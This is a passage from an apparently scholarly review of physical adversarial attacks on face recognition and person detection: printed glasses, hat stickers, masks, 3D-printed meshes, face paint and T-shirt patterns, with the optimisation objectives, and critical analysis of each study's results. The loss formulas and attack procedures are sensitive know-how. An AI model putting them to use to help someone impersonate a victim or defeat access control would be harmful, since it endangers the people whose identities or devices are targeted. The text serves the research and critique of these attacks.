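The first was measurement. Each wearer put on the frame and moved their head up and down, from side to side and in a circle while the team took 45 photographs. In each photograph, the positions of the green dots showed how the frame appeared from the camera's angle. The team used them to calculate a projective transformation, which redraws a flat picture as it would look from another angle, so that a rectangle can become a lopsided four-sided shape. They then trained the generator on

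$$x+\theta_x\big(G(z)\big)$$

where $\theta_x$ is the transformation for photograph $x$. In 2016, the program had only shifted and rotated the glasses in the plane of the image. Now it could calculate how the pattern would look on a head that had turned slightly.

The team generated 48 patterns for each attack and kept the one that worked best digitally. They then printed it on glossy paper with an inkjet printer and attached it to the front of the same frame. They used the 3D printer only to make a frame whose shape matched the digital model.

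### Results with the head moving

Sharif, Bauer and Bhagavatula again wore the glasses, in an indoor setting like the one in 2016. They repeated the head movements on video, and the team tested about 75 frames per attack. The table shows the share of frames in which each wearer dodged recognition, first with the new method and then with the 2016 method.

| Network | Sharif | Bauer | Bhagavatula |
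|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 100% / 0% | 97% / 98% | 96% / 100% |
| VGG, 143 people | 98% / 0% | 100% / 87% | 100% / 82% |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 81% / 0% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 100% / 36% | 97% / 97% | 100% / 99% |

Dodging succeeded in an average of 67% of frames with the old method and 97% with the new one. Nearly all of that gap comes from Sharif, whose average rose from 9% to 95%. The other two wearers' combined average rose from 95% to 99%. The paper reports that the overall difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but with only three wearers, it is hard to know how many other people would benefit as much as Sharif did.

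The old method had worked for Sharif on a 143-person VGG network in 2016. No test separated the effect of the changed training from that of the larger head movements. The new method also changed several things at once, including the generator, the measured head angles and the choice among 48 patterns, so the results don't show which change helped most.

Impersonation improved for all three wearers. The "above threshold" column counts only frames in which the network's confidence in the target was high enough for a cautious operator to accept the match.

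| Network | Wearer | Target | Targets tried | New method | New method, above threshold | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 | Sharif | A colleague | 1 | 100% | 74% | 0% |
| VGG, 10 | Bauer | Milla Jovovich | 2 | 88% | 0% | 63% |
| VGG, 10 | Bhagavatula | Brad Pitt | 1 | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| VGG, 143 | Sharif | Alicia Keys | 2 | 89% | 41% | 0% |
| VGG, 143 | Bauer | Ashton Kutcher | 2 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
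| VGG, 143 | Bhagavatula | Daniel Radcliffe | 2 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 | Sharif | Brad Pitt | 2 | 28% | 23% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 10 | Bauer | Brad Pitt | 2 | 65% | 55% | 43% |
| OpenFace, 10 | Bhagavatula | A colleague | 1 | 98% | 95% | 67% |
| OpenFace, 143 | Sharif | Carson Daly | 1 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenFace, 143 | Bauer | Aaron Eckhart | 4 | 99% | 25% | 92% |
| OpenFace, 143 | Bhagavatula | Eva Mendes | 2 | 53% | 39% | 3% |

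Sharif and colleagues report averages of 70% for the new method and 31% for the old, but the new method's twelve figures in the table average 68%. With the threshold, the new method's average falls to 37%, and four of the twelve impersonations fail completely.

The number of targets tried matters more. When an impersonation failed, usually because the printer couldn't reproduce the pattern, the team picked another target at random and tried again. They tried 22 targets to get 12 results, and counted Bhagavatula's 3% result as Daniel Radcliffe among the successes. If the ten abandoned targets counted as complete failures, the average would be about 37% even without a threshold. The table also compares the old and new methods on the targets the team settled on for the new one, which probably favors the new method. An intruder who only needs to pass as any one of a hundred employees can also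 switch targets, but a thief trying to unlock a specific person's phone can't.

### Changing the light

A printed colour looks different to a camera in dim and bright light. The team measured this difference for their glasses and fitted cubic polynomials to it, of the form $a+bv+cv^2+dv^3$ extended to three colour channels. Given a colour under the room's normal light, the polynomials predict how it will appear at another brightness. Before pasting the glasses into a photograph, the program used the polynomials to adjust their colours to that photograph's light level. Polynomials are differentiable, so the gradient could pass back through them to the generator.

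To test the effect of lighting, the team placed a 150-watt lamp to the wearer's left and used a dimmer to vary the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a brightly lit shop. They trained each generator on 20 photographs taken across five light levels. Dodging succeeded in 96% of frames on average and impersonation in 61%, close to the results with a moving head.

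To test whether the polynomials were responsible, they repeated Sharif's four dodging attacks without them. His average success fell from 88% to 40%. This result comes from one wearer, the one for whom the 2016 glasses had also worked worst, although Bauer's lecture slides present it as a general loss of 50%. The statistical evidence was also borderline (p = 0.06). It is still reasonable to conclude that lighting can make a pattern fail if the design doesn't allow for it, especially since the 2016 method did poorly in informal tests under changing light.

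The team varied lighting and head movement in separate tests, but both would change at once for someone walking through a shop. Outdoor daylight is also far brighter than any lighting the team tested.

### How much does turning the head matter?

The team fitted a logistic regression to all the test images to estimate how head angle, light and other factors affected the odds of a misidentification, meaning the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On the VGG networks, each degree that the wearer turned away from the camera, vertically or horizontally, multiplied these odds by about 0.94. A ten-degree turn multiplied them by about 0.53.

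The paper describes the result as a fall in the "likelihood of success", and Bauer's slides describe it as a fall in the success rate. Both descriptions make the effect sound larger than it is for a strong attack. A pattern that works 97% of the time from the front has odds of about 32 to 1. Turning the head ten degrees multiplies those odds by 0.53, giving about 17 to 1, or a 94% success rate. If a pattern works only half the time from the front, the same turn would reduce its success rate to about 35%. Turning the head is therefore a much bigger problem for a weak impersonation than for a strong dodge.

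On the OpenFace networks, tilting the head ten degrees up or down roughly tripled the odds of misidentification. Turning sideways appeared to hurt the attack more than it did on VGG, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.06). Brightness made no significant difference over the range tested, which fits the results with the lighting model.

In the photographs used for training, the wearers' heads moved through about 13 degrees vertically and 17 degrees horizontally. This is similar to the average difference in head angle between two photographs of celebrities in a public collection, so it is a fair test for someone roughly facing a camera, but it provides little evidence about ceiling cameras or faces in profile.

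### Did the glasses look real?

The 301 people in the online study each saw 15 real designs and 15 attack patterns, all on the same eyeglass outline. They judged real designs to be real 61% of the time, generated patterns 47% (45% for those made for physical attacks), and the 2016 method's printable patterns 34%. The generator therefore closed less than half of the gap between the 2016 patterns and real designs.

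Sharif and colleagues emphasized the best patterns over the average. Participants judged the most convincing 14% of the physical patterns to be real at least 60% of the time, about as often as the better half of the real designs. This comparison is sensible because an attacker can generate many patterns and wear the one that looks best. But in the physical tests the team chose among 48 patterns by how well they fooled the network, and the best-looking pattern may not be the most effective. Selecting the top 14% after seeing the votes also favours patterns that happened to get generous judges.

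Eyeglass patterns looked less realistic when the attack was harder. Participants judged patterns made for one person's digital dodging attack to be real 52% of the time, but patterns that had to work for many people only 38% of the time.

### Glasses for people the attacker never photographed

A universal pattern is meant to work for many wearers, including people whose photographs the attacker didn't use. If such patterns exist, someone could make a few pairs of glasses and sell them to strangers. In 2016, by contrast, every attack needed its own calculation and a new set of photographs.

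To make universal glasses, the team trained the generator on photographs of many people at once. With large groups, the patterns stopped resembling real glasses, so the team sorted the people into clusters of about ten with similar embeddings and trained a separate generator for each cluster. They then produced 100 candidate pairs and looked for a small set that would help as many people as possible. Checking every possible set would take too long, so they started with the pair that worked for the most people, then repeatedly added the pair that worked for the most people still recognised. In theory, this greedy method is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many people as the best possible set.

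A set of ten pairs of glasses, trained on 100 of the 143 people, let 92% of the remaining people dodge the VGG network and 94% dodge OpenFace. With five pairs trained on only five people, more than half of the others could dodge either network.

These figures count a person as a success if at least one of the pairs works for them. Suppose one pair of glasses works for five people out of ten, a second works for three of the others, and a third works for one more. The set covers nine people, although no pair works for more than half of the ten. Someone who bought all three would also need access to the system, or to a good copy of it, to find out which pair worked for her. According to Bauer's slides, the best single pair worked for a little over 50% of people on the VGG network, and the best five pairs covered more than 85%. The single-pair figure is more relevant to someone who has to choose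 her glasses before leaving home.

Even these results are probably optimistic. The team selected the pairs using the same test photographs on which they measured success, so the selected pairs fit those photographs better than they would fit new ones. There was only one test photograph per person, and all the glasses were digital. However, the team deliberately used photographs that the networks recognised with high confidence, which would lower the measured success.

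In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), an earlier version of the same paper, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues wrote that about five pairs of glasses would let about 90% of "the population" avoid recognition. That population was the people not used for training, 43 of them when the team trained on 100 people. The team didn't test universal glasses on real wearers because doing so would have required too many people.

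### From one network to another

The team also used the four networks to test whether attacks transferred between designs. They took images that had dodged a network of one design and gave them to the network of the other design that recognised the same number of people.

| Direction | Pasted glasses | Worn glasses |
|---|---|---|
| VGG to OpenFace, 10 people | 63% | 44% |
| VGG to OpenFace, 143 people | 88% | 52% |
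| OpenFace to VGG, 10 people | 10% | 28% |
| OpenFace to VGG, 143 people | 12% | 20% |

Universal glasses followed the same pattern in simulation, where 82% of the dodges that worked against the larger VGG network also worked against the larger OpenFace network, and 26% transferred in the other direction.

Part of the imbalance probably comes from OpenFace being easier to confuse. Even after the team trained the networks on faces with glasses, ordinary generated glasses made the two OpenFace networks misidentify people 14% and 22% of the time, compared with 3% and 5% for VGG. Some of the apparent transfer to OpenFace may therefore depend little on the particular pattern. The reason worn glasses transferred to VGG better than pasted ones is less clear.

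Physical transfer rates were much higher in the 2019 paper than in the 2018 version, where Sharif and colleagues reported rates between 0% and 18%. The 2019 paper doesn't explain the increase. The team didn't design the patterns to transfer in either version, so an attacker who aimed for transfer might do better.

The 2019 test was still easier than attacking an unknown system, because the team had trained all the networks to recognise the same local volunteers and celebrities. Tong and colleagues later found that knowing a network's design helps a black-box attacker significantly more than knowing its training data. The VGG and OpenFace designs differ a lot, so the 2019 attack at least did not rely on knowing the target's design.

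### Two defences that did not stop the attack

The paper also tested two ways of protecting a face recognition network, one of which was to include more glasses in its training photographs. Ordinary glasses had caused many errors on the larger VGG network, perhaps because some people had no photographs with glasses in the training set. The team added two copies of every VGG training photograph with harmless generated glasses pasted on, and the error rate fell from 27% to about 5%. OpenFace needed ten copies per photograph for the ten-person network and 100 for the larger one, and it remained less reliable.

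The extra photographs reduced accidental errors, but attacks on the networks trained with them still had dodging rates of 97% to 100%. Sharif and colleagues describe adding the photographs as following adversarial training techniques, but the added glasses were ordinary ones. Adversarial training would have recomputed the glasses as the network learned, to exploit its current weaknesses. The defense's failure is therefore little evidence about how well training on real attacks would work. The team also didn't run the new attack on networks trained without the extra photographs, so it isn't known how much harder the photographs made the attack.

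The other defence was a detector, a small additional network that uses the signals inside the VGG network to estimate whether an image contains an attack. The team trained it on 20 photographs of each of 170 people and an attacked version of every photograph. When tested on 20 new people, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

They then added the detector's error to the generator's objective, so that training moved the patterns towards fooling both networks at once. Dodging still succeeded every time in simulation. Impersonation succeeded in 100% of attempts on the ten-person network and 90% on the larger one, compared with 100% and 88% without a detector. The detector's earlier perfect test score came from attacks made without it in mind, but an attacker who can calculate its gradient can train patterns to fool it too.

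Having to evade the detector made the patterns slightly less convincing. Participants judged patterns that evaded it to be real 43% of the time, compared with 49% for digital patterns in general. The test also favored the attacker in some ways. It counted the detector as fooled whenever the detector rated an image more likely harmless than not, but a cautious operator could set a stricter threshold. Nobody wore the glasses in this test, so it doesn't show whether a printed pattern could fool both networks at once.

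In his doctoral thesis, *Practical Inference-Time Attacks Against Machine-Learning Systems and a Defense Against Them*, Sharif (2019) later proposed a defence in which several networks vote. Each is trained to give a different wrong answer to the same attack, so that no wrong answer gets enough votes to win. He reported that it resisted attacks, including those made with adversarial generative nets, better than the best earlier defences.

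The researchers had no such defence when they published the 2018 version. Airports were already starting to use face recognition, so the team notified the US Transportation Security Administration of their findings and suggested a simpler precaution, asking people to take off their glasses, hats and possibly jewellery before the camera scans their faces.

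## Do the attacks work on newer systems and on systems the attacker cannot inspect?

The networks that Sharif and colleagues fooled with worn glasses had all been trained on the wearers' faces. An open-set system such as ArcFace compares faces without having been trained on them, so the attacker has to change the angle between the embedding of her new image and a stored embedding.

### Turning an embedding

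The cosine of that angle is the similarity score from the example of Alice and Bob. It runs from 1, for embeddings that point the same way, to −1, for opposite ones. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, use it directly as the attacker's loss. If $x'$ is a photograph of the wearer with the pattern on, and $f(x')$ is its embedding, the attacker minimizes one of

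$$L_{\text{dodge}}=\cos\big(f(x'),\,e_{\text{wearer}}\big)\qquad L_{\text{impersonate}}=-\cos\big(f(x'),\,e_{\text{target}}\big)$$

where $e_{\text{wearer}}$ and $e_{\text{target}}$ are the embeddings of ordinary photographs of the two people. Printed attacks usually add the total variation penalty from 2016. Pautov and colleagues print the two losses with their signs reversed, presumably by mistake, since minimizing them as written would make the wearer easier to recognise.

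Newer systems are in one way simpler to attack than a closed-set network, because the attacker doesn't need to know who else is in the system. She can compute a dodge from just a photograph of herself, and an impersonation from just a photograph of the target. But an impersonation must reach a threshold that she may not know, whereas in a closed-set network without a threshold the target only had to score highest.

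That threshold depends on how many false acceptances the operator tolerates. According to Komkov and Petiushko, ArcFace's threshold on one public test ranges from 0.328 for one false acceptance in ten to 0.823 for one in a thousand. They therefore reported similarities instead of success rates, and several later papers do the same.

### Printed patches and a hat

Pautov and colleagues attacked ArcFace with grey patterns on glasses, the forehead and the nose. Two of the researchers served as the attackers. They first wore a printed chessboard where the pattern would go, photographed it from several angles and marked the corners of its squares. This showed how a flat pattern would bend on a curved face, so their program could bend the attack pattern in the same way.

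Without a patch, the wearers' similarity to their own stored embeddings was 0.65 to 0.70, and their similarity to the people they wanted to impersonate was below 0.30. The table gives the average similarities with a patch on.

| Pattern | Similarity to | Photographs used to compute it | New photographs, pattern pasted in | New photographs, pattern worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Wearer | 0.041 | 0.317 | 0.305 |
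| Glasses | Target | 0.648 | 0.451 | 0.363 |
| Forehead | Wearer | −0.053 | 0.273 | 0.323 |
| Forehead | Target | 0.221 | 0.421 | 0.391 |

For the glasses, similarity to the target fell by 0.20 when the team pasted the pattern into new photographs, and by another 0.09 when they printed and wore it. Most of the drop came before printing, because the pattern had adapted too closely to the 14 photographs the program had used. The forehead pattern's similarity to the target rose on new photographs, and the paper doesn't explain why.

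Both patterns worked as dodges, because the wearer's similarity to himself fell below even the most lenient threshold above. They were weak as impersonations, because the target scored only slightly higher than the wearer, and a similarity of 0.36 or 0.39 would pass only a very lenient threshold. These results come from five test photographs for the glasses and three for the forehead. The nose patch failed once printed, at every size the team tried.

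Komkov and Petiushko attacked ArcFace with a rectangular sticker on a hat. They chose a rectangle so the wearer wouldn't have to cut out a complicated shape, and their program modelled how the sticker would bend and tilt on the hat. They used ArcFace's weights to compute a separate sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36, and photographed everyone from the front in even light. For nine of the ten, similarity to their own stored embedding fell below 0.2. It fell by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children under ten, whom ArcFace already matched less closely when they wore the hat without a sticker.

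The comparison was with the same hat, so the hat can't explain the drop. Even a blank sticker might cause part of it. The researchers photographed everyone with a blank sticker, but only to measure its shape.

Four of the ten wearers then posed with the same stickers in eight head positions and three kinds of lighting. Similarity stayed below 0.2 when they leaned forward, which showed the camera more of the sticker, and rose gradually as they lifted their heads. The sticker worked best low on the face, so the wearers pulled their hats down to their eyes. The stickers still lowered similarity on other networks with different designs and training data, but by less.

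### One mask for thirty people

Each of these patterns suited one wearer. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) computed a universal pattern, meant to work for any wearer, and put it on a fabric face mask. The pandemic had made such masks ordinary. They optimized the pattern on 500 photographs of 100 people, minimizing the average similarity between each masked face and the same person's stored embedding. They used a 3D reconstruction of each face to wrap the pattern around the nose and cheeks. In simulation, the universal mask lowered the average similarity from about 0.7 to about 0.1, nearly as far as masks computed for individual wearers.

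In the physical test, 15 men and 15 women walked along a corridor in view of a surveillance camera, once with a bare face and once with each of six masks. The system ran the same ArcFace network that the team had used to compute the pattern.

| Mask | Frames in which the system recognised the wearer |
|---|---|
| None | 74.83% |
| Random colours | 54.76% |
| Ordinary blue mask | 53.04% |
| Picture of a man's lower face | 30.85% |
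| Picture of a woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Computed pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Computed pattern on paper | 4.61% |

The system identified a person only after recognising them in seven frames out of ten. By that rule, the fabric mask hid 29 of the 30 wearers, and none of the comparison masks hid more than five. This is much better evidence than the 2016 experiment's, because the comparison masks separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering half the face. The threshold of 0.38 was also fairly lenient, with a false acceptance rate of 1%, which made it harder to avoid recognition.

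However, the team had the network's weights. They got similar results when they ran the recorded faces through other networks, but all nine networks in the study used the same basic design, ResNet, with differences in the number of layers and the training loss.

### Why patterns fail on other networks

A pattern can exploit something peculiar to the network on which the attacker computed it. One remedy is to use several substitute networks at once, called an ensemble. Zolfi and colleagues averaged the similarity over a set $J$ of networks:

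$$L=\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}\cos\big(f_j(x'),\,e_j\big)$$

A change that fools only one network does little to lower this average. In simulations, a mask computed on a single network fooled that network at least as well as the ensemble's mask did, but the ensemble's mask was the most effective across the whole group. Single-network masks worked better on networks with similar designs. A mask computed on the 100-layer ArcFace network lowered similarity to 0.168 on the 50-layer version and 0.282 on the 18-layer one.

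Attackers also use momentum, which means that each step follows a running total of past gradients instead of the latest one alone:

$$g\leftarrow\mu g+\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_1}\qquad p\leftarrow p-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, $\mu$ is the share of the old total that carries over, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.9 and a pixel's total is 0.5. If its next slope is −0.1, the new total is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, which is still positive, so the pixel keeps moving the same way. Momentum thus keeps the pixel from changing direction during brief reversals in the slope, which may reflect one photograph or one quirk of the network.

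In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021), Xiao, Gao and colleagues pasted computed glasses into photographs and submitted them to two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. As they allowed larger colour changes, success against networks not used in the calculation first rose and then fell. Starting the calculation from the target's face instead of the attacker's improved transfer to those networks. Both results suggest that the calculation was settling on patterns suited to the substitute network used to compute them, even when more widely effective patterns were available.

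To solve this, they restricted the pattern to what a neural network that generates realistic faces can produce. They adjusted the network's inputs rather than the pixels, so every pattern the program tried resembled part of a face. The table gives success rates for glasses computed on ArcFace.

| Method | Dodging, Face++ | Dodging, Aliyun | Impersonation, Face++ | Impersonation, Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
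| Momentum alone | 0% | 18.0% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
| Momentum, random image changes and blurred gradients | 16.3% | 73.5% | 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Face generator | 79.8% | 99.0% | 34.3% | 17.0% |
| The target's own eye region, pasted in | not tested | not tested | 24.3% | 9.0% |

Without the generator, these patterns impersonated people less often than a cut-out of the target's eye region did, and the cut-out requires no calculation. The generator also had to be trained on faces for the patterns to transfer well to other networks. Patterns from a generator trained on cars still fooled ArcFace 98.5% of the time but fooled another network, CosFace, only 9.5% of the time, compared with 58% for the face generator. Different recognition networks probably respond more similarly to eyes and eyebrows than to abstract textures because they all learned from faces.

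Only one volunteer wore these glasses, in three impersonation attempts. The new method raised his similarity to all three targets on CosFace, but only to between 0.12 and 0.27. Xiao and colleagues did not report success rates for the physical attacks.

### A printed piece of another face

Yang and colleagues extended the idea to three dimensions with AT3D, a coloured mesh that the attacker 3D-prints and sticks to her face. In the 2019 glasses, only the supporting frame was 3D-printed. The AT3D mesh covering the eyes and nose has 35,709 points, and adjusting them separately produces jagged surfaces that work poorly against other systems. The team instead adjusted the 224 numbers that a statistical model uses to describe a face's shape, expression and colouring. In simulated attempts to impersonate people on one commercial service, the mesh succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 36% for the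 best flat pattern.

They then tested printed meshes on 50 pairs of attacker and victim. On three commercial recognition services (Amazon, Face++ and Tencent), the attackers' average similarity to their victims rose from 9–24% to 75–84%. Each of four commercial services for detecting fakes accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 disguised faces. Flat patterns look wrong on depth and infrared cameras, but the mesh has the three-dimensional shape of a face.

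The team also tried two phones and two access control systems, but did not report which device produced which result. One device accepted 23 of the 50 attackers. Its recognition software alone would have accepted 33, but its check for fakes stopped ten of them. The other three devices accepted six, seven and three out of ten attackers. These are the strongest physical impersonation results against commercial products discussed here, and the attackers had no access to the products' networks.

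They don't prove that the calculation mattered much, though. The program started from the victim's facial shape and colouring, so the attacker wore something close to a partial mask of the victim. Yang and colleagues compared the mesh with a bare face but not with an unmodified print of the victim's eyes and nose. That comparison would have been useful because pasted eye regions did well in the simulations by Xiao and colleagues.

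### A forehead patch built from scores

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, September 2025) describes a method that needs no gradient. The program starts with a blank rectangle on the forehead and generates about 32 random, soft-edged spots. It adds each spot in turn, gets a similarity score from ArcFace, and keeps the spot that lowers the score most. It repeats this process, sometimes starting again from a blank patch to avoid getting stuck. A run takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries.

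Every patch is grey, and its right half mirrors its left. These limits made the attack stronger. In simulation, allowing colour cut success from 80.7% to 70.1% on ArcFace and from 86.4% to 58.2% on FaceNet, which the program had never queried. Dropping the symmetry reduced success by a similar amount. The strip just above the eyebrows accounted for most of the patch's effect, as Pautov and colleagues had also found with their forehead patch.

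Ten people wore printed patches and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, while moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The team added ten reference photographs of each participant to two public collections of faces, then compared the video frames with those collections. ArcFace misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%.

It seems odd that the patch worked better on the network it was not designed for. The team's simulated comparisons suggest a reason.

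| Forehead patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle without a computed pattern | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Computed pattern | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

Someone else's forehead, without the computed pattern, fooled FaceNet two times out of three. Much of the apparent transfer therefore reflects FaceNet's weakness, much as the 2019 glasses transferred more easily from VGG to OpenFace than from OpenFace to VGG. The computed pattern still added 18 percentage points on FaceNet and 41 on SphereFace, so some of the transfer is real. It is unclear how much of it remains after printing, because the team gave no physical results for a bare forehead or a plain patch.

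The result has other limitations. The paper calls the patch universal, but its algorithm uses two photographs of a single person. FaceNet was also ten years old by then. Wang and colleagues likewise found that physical attacks in the 40 papers they surveyed mostly targeted classic networks. Kaznacheev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test commercial systems.

### A pattern on a phone screen

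In March 2026, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues did test one in *From Pixels to Reality*. The attacker displays the pattern on a smartphone held near the mouth instead of wearing it, which avoids the problem of printing colours. A server computes the pattern from an uploaded portrait in ten minutes to an hour, using an ensemble of ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace.

Five volunteers tried personalised patterns, shown on a phone, against a commercial face recognition camera whose software the team could not inspect. The best version prevented the camera from identifying them correctly in 56% of trials. Three earlier attacks, shown the same way, did so in 24% to 28%. The team reported that a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not stop the camera from recognising the person, but gave no figures.

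Leonenkova and colleagues got the 56% with the smoothness penalty and 48% without it. The version with the penalty also did better on both of the other systems they tested, Face++ and a small published network called MobileFaceNet. Despite these results, they claim that dropping the penalty improves transfer, since a screen can display abrupt changes of colour.

The smoother pattern reduced the similarity between a person's plain and altered photographs to 0.15 on MobileFaceNet but only to 0.755 on Face++. The two systems' scores may not be on the same scale, but the improvement on Face++ was slight, since earlier attacks had already reduced the Face++ score to 0.784.

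### Stripes and chevrons in face paint

The largest of the recent physical tests used face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) wanted a pattern that anyone could copy by hand, so they considered only stripes and chevrons. Their program adjusts the width, angle and colours of the bands to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person, which leaves far fewer choices than adjusting every pixel. The team computed patterns on four networks and tested them on ten, including three vision transformers, a newer design than the convolutional networks most earlier attacks targeted.

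Before painting anyone, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to add the patterns to photographs of 32 people. To check that the image generator wasn't itself making the faces unrecognisable, they also had it redraw the faces without a pattern, and the networks still matched almost all of these. The most effective pattern, a chevron, cut the networks' average accuracy to 26%.

Three painters then painted 20 volunteers with that chevron, a random pattern and a striped pattern in a limited range of colours. Each application took five to ten minutes. The team took 1,120 photographs of painted and unpainted faces, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how often selected networks matched the photographs correctly, along with averages for all ten networks.

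| Network | No paint | Random pattern, worn | Chevron, simulated | Chevron, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6% | 90.0% | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5% | 90.8% | 16.2% | 48.7% |
| IResNet, 50 layers | 99.4% | 95.7% | 31.0% | 80.1% |
| IResNet, 100 layers | 100% | 98.4% | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100% | 97.1% | 49.7% | 90.7% |
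| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| Average of all ten | 99.5% | 94.9% | 26.2% | 80.2% |

On real faces, the average network still matched four photographs in five. Calculating the pattern had some effect, since the chevron reduced average accuracy by 19 percentage points and the random pattern by only five. But most of that effect came from FaceNet and from networks trained on artificial faces. The simulation greatly overstated the chevron's effect on the 100-layer IResNet, which matched 12% of the simulated chevron faces but 95% of the painted ones. Even TransFace, the network used to compute the chevron, matched 91% of the painted faces.

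The simulation used pictures from a public collection, while the painted volunteers posed for clear photographs in steady light, each within a single day. Borsukiewicz and colleagues argue that these conditions made the volunteers unusually easy to recognize. The paint consistently lowered the similarity scores, but often not below the threshold for a match, so it might work better against a stricter threshold or in a search through millions of people. Several volunteers reported that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they were painted, but the team did not count these failures or report whether the random pattern also caused them.

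More systematic evidence on this point is scarce. Wei and colleagues write that research on physical attacks has yet to properly study the effect of changing thresholds, including in open-set verification. Borsukiewicz and colleagues present their paint as a way to raise the cost of mass surveillance, but note that covering the face would usually be simpler and hide a person better.

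## Can a pattern on clothing defeat face recognition?

A pattern on a shirt can't change the embedding of the wearer's face, because the shirt is outside the image that the recognition network receives. ArcFace, for example, uses a small square cropped around the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing the shirt doesn't change the pixels in that square, so the gradient for the shirt's pixels is zero. A scarf or collar that reaches the chin can enter the square, but then it acts as a pattern worn on the face, like the fabric masks of Zolfi and colleagues.

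Clothing can therefore only interfere with an earlier step or with different software. It can hide the body from a person detector, which matters if a system looks for people before it looks for faces. It can confuse software that matches people by build and dress. It can also carry a printed face, which gives the software a second face to detect. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, treat detection and identification as separate tasks with separate attacks, and add that a surveillance system may use several cameras and several cues at once, such as face and gait.

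### Lowering a detector's confidence

Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, a person detector. It divides a 416-by-416-pixel image into a 13-by-13 grid and proposes 845 boxes at once, five per cell. Each box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object, and class scores for categories such as person and dog. The software drops the weak boxes and keeps only the best of any strong ones that overlap.

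Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) explain in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that this redundancy makes a detector harder to fool than a classifier. Suppose three overlapping boxes around Alice score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the detector accepts anything above 0.5. A pattern that lowers only the first score to 0.1 doesn't hide her, because the detector keeps the 0.8 box.

Thys's team therefore searched for a patch that lowers the highest score in the image, with penalties for abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours. They pasted the patch onto the pedestrians in a collection of photographs and compared three choices of which score to lower.

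| Patch | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower both scores multiplied together | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower the objectness score | 26.5% |

The first figure is 100% by construction because the team used YOLOv2's own detections of people in the unaltered photographs as the correct answers. Lowering only the "person" score tended to make the detector report a different object in the same place. One patch whose optimization objective included this score came to resemble a teddy bear.

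The team then printed a patch about 40 cm square on cardboard and held it in front of the body. It seemed to work well on video if the person held it in the right position, but the team gave no success rate. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* lists this test as the first physical attack on person detection.

Wu's team penalised every threatening box instead of only the strongest:

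$$L_{\text{obj}}=\sum_i \max(s_i+1,\;0)^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the raw score of box $i$, and a positive score means that the detector reports a person there. Boxes with scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3 contribute 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0. The calculation therefore focuses on lowering the highest scores, continues to lower those just below zero, and ignores those already far below it.

### Averaging over random transformations

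A patch on a moving person appears larger or smaller, tilted, blurred, and brighter or darker from one video frame to the next. Attackers deal with this by minimizing the average loss over many random changes, a method called expectation over transformation. If $x_i\oplus t(p)$ is photograph $i$ with the pattern $p$ pasted on after a random transformation $t$, the attacker solves

$$\min_p\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(x_i\oplus t(p)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,TV(p)$$

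where $M$ is the number of photographs and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the smoothness penalty. No program can try every transformation, so it draws a few at random at each step and follows the gradient of their average. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, list typical ranges, including rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and sizes from a quarter to one and a quarter times the original. The small shifts and rotations that Sharif and colleagues applied to their glasses in 2016 were a simple version of the same idea.

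Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pattern lowers the detector's confidence to 0.05 when upright but leaves it at 0.90 when tilted, while a second pattern lowers it to 0.30 in both positions. The averages are 0.475 and 0.30, so the second pattern is chosen for its lower average. With a detection threshold of 0.5, the second pattern hides the wearer in both positions, while the first fails when it is tilted.

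The benefit of random changes can be modest. Wu's team compared their patch with one made using only random resizing. The patch made with all the random changes did better on average precision, a standard measure of a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but its advantage was smaller when the team counted how often people went undetected.

### Cloth that wrinkles

Rotating and resizing a flat picture doesn't reproduce how a T-shirt moves when its wearer walks. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measured the movement of real cloth. The researchers printed a checkerboard on a T-shirt and recorded 40 videos, each five to ten seconds long, of someone moving in it. Software located up to 128 checkerboard corners in each frame and matched them between frames.

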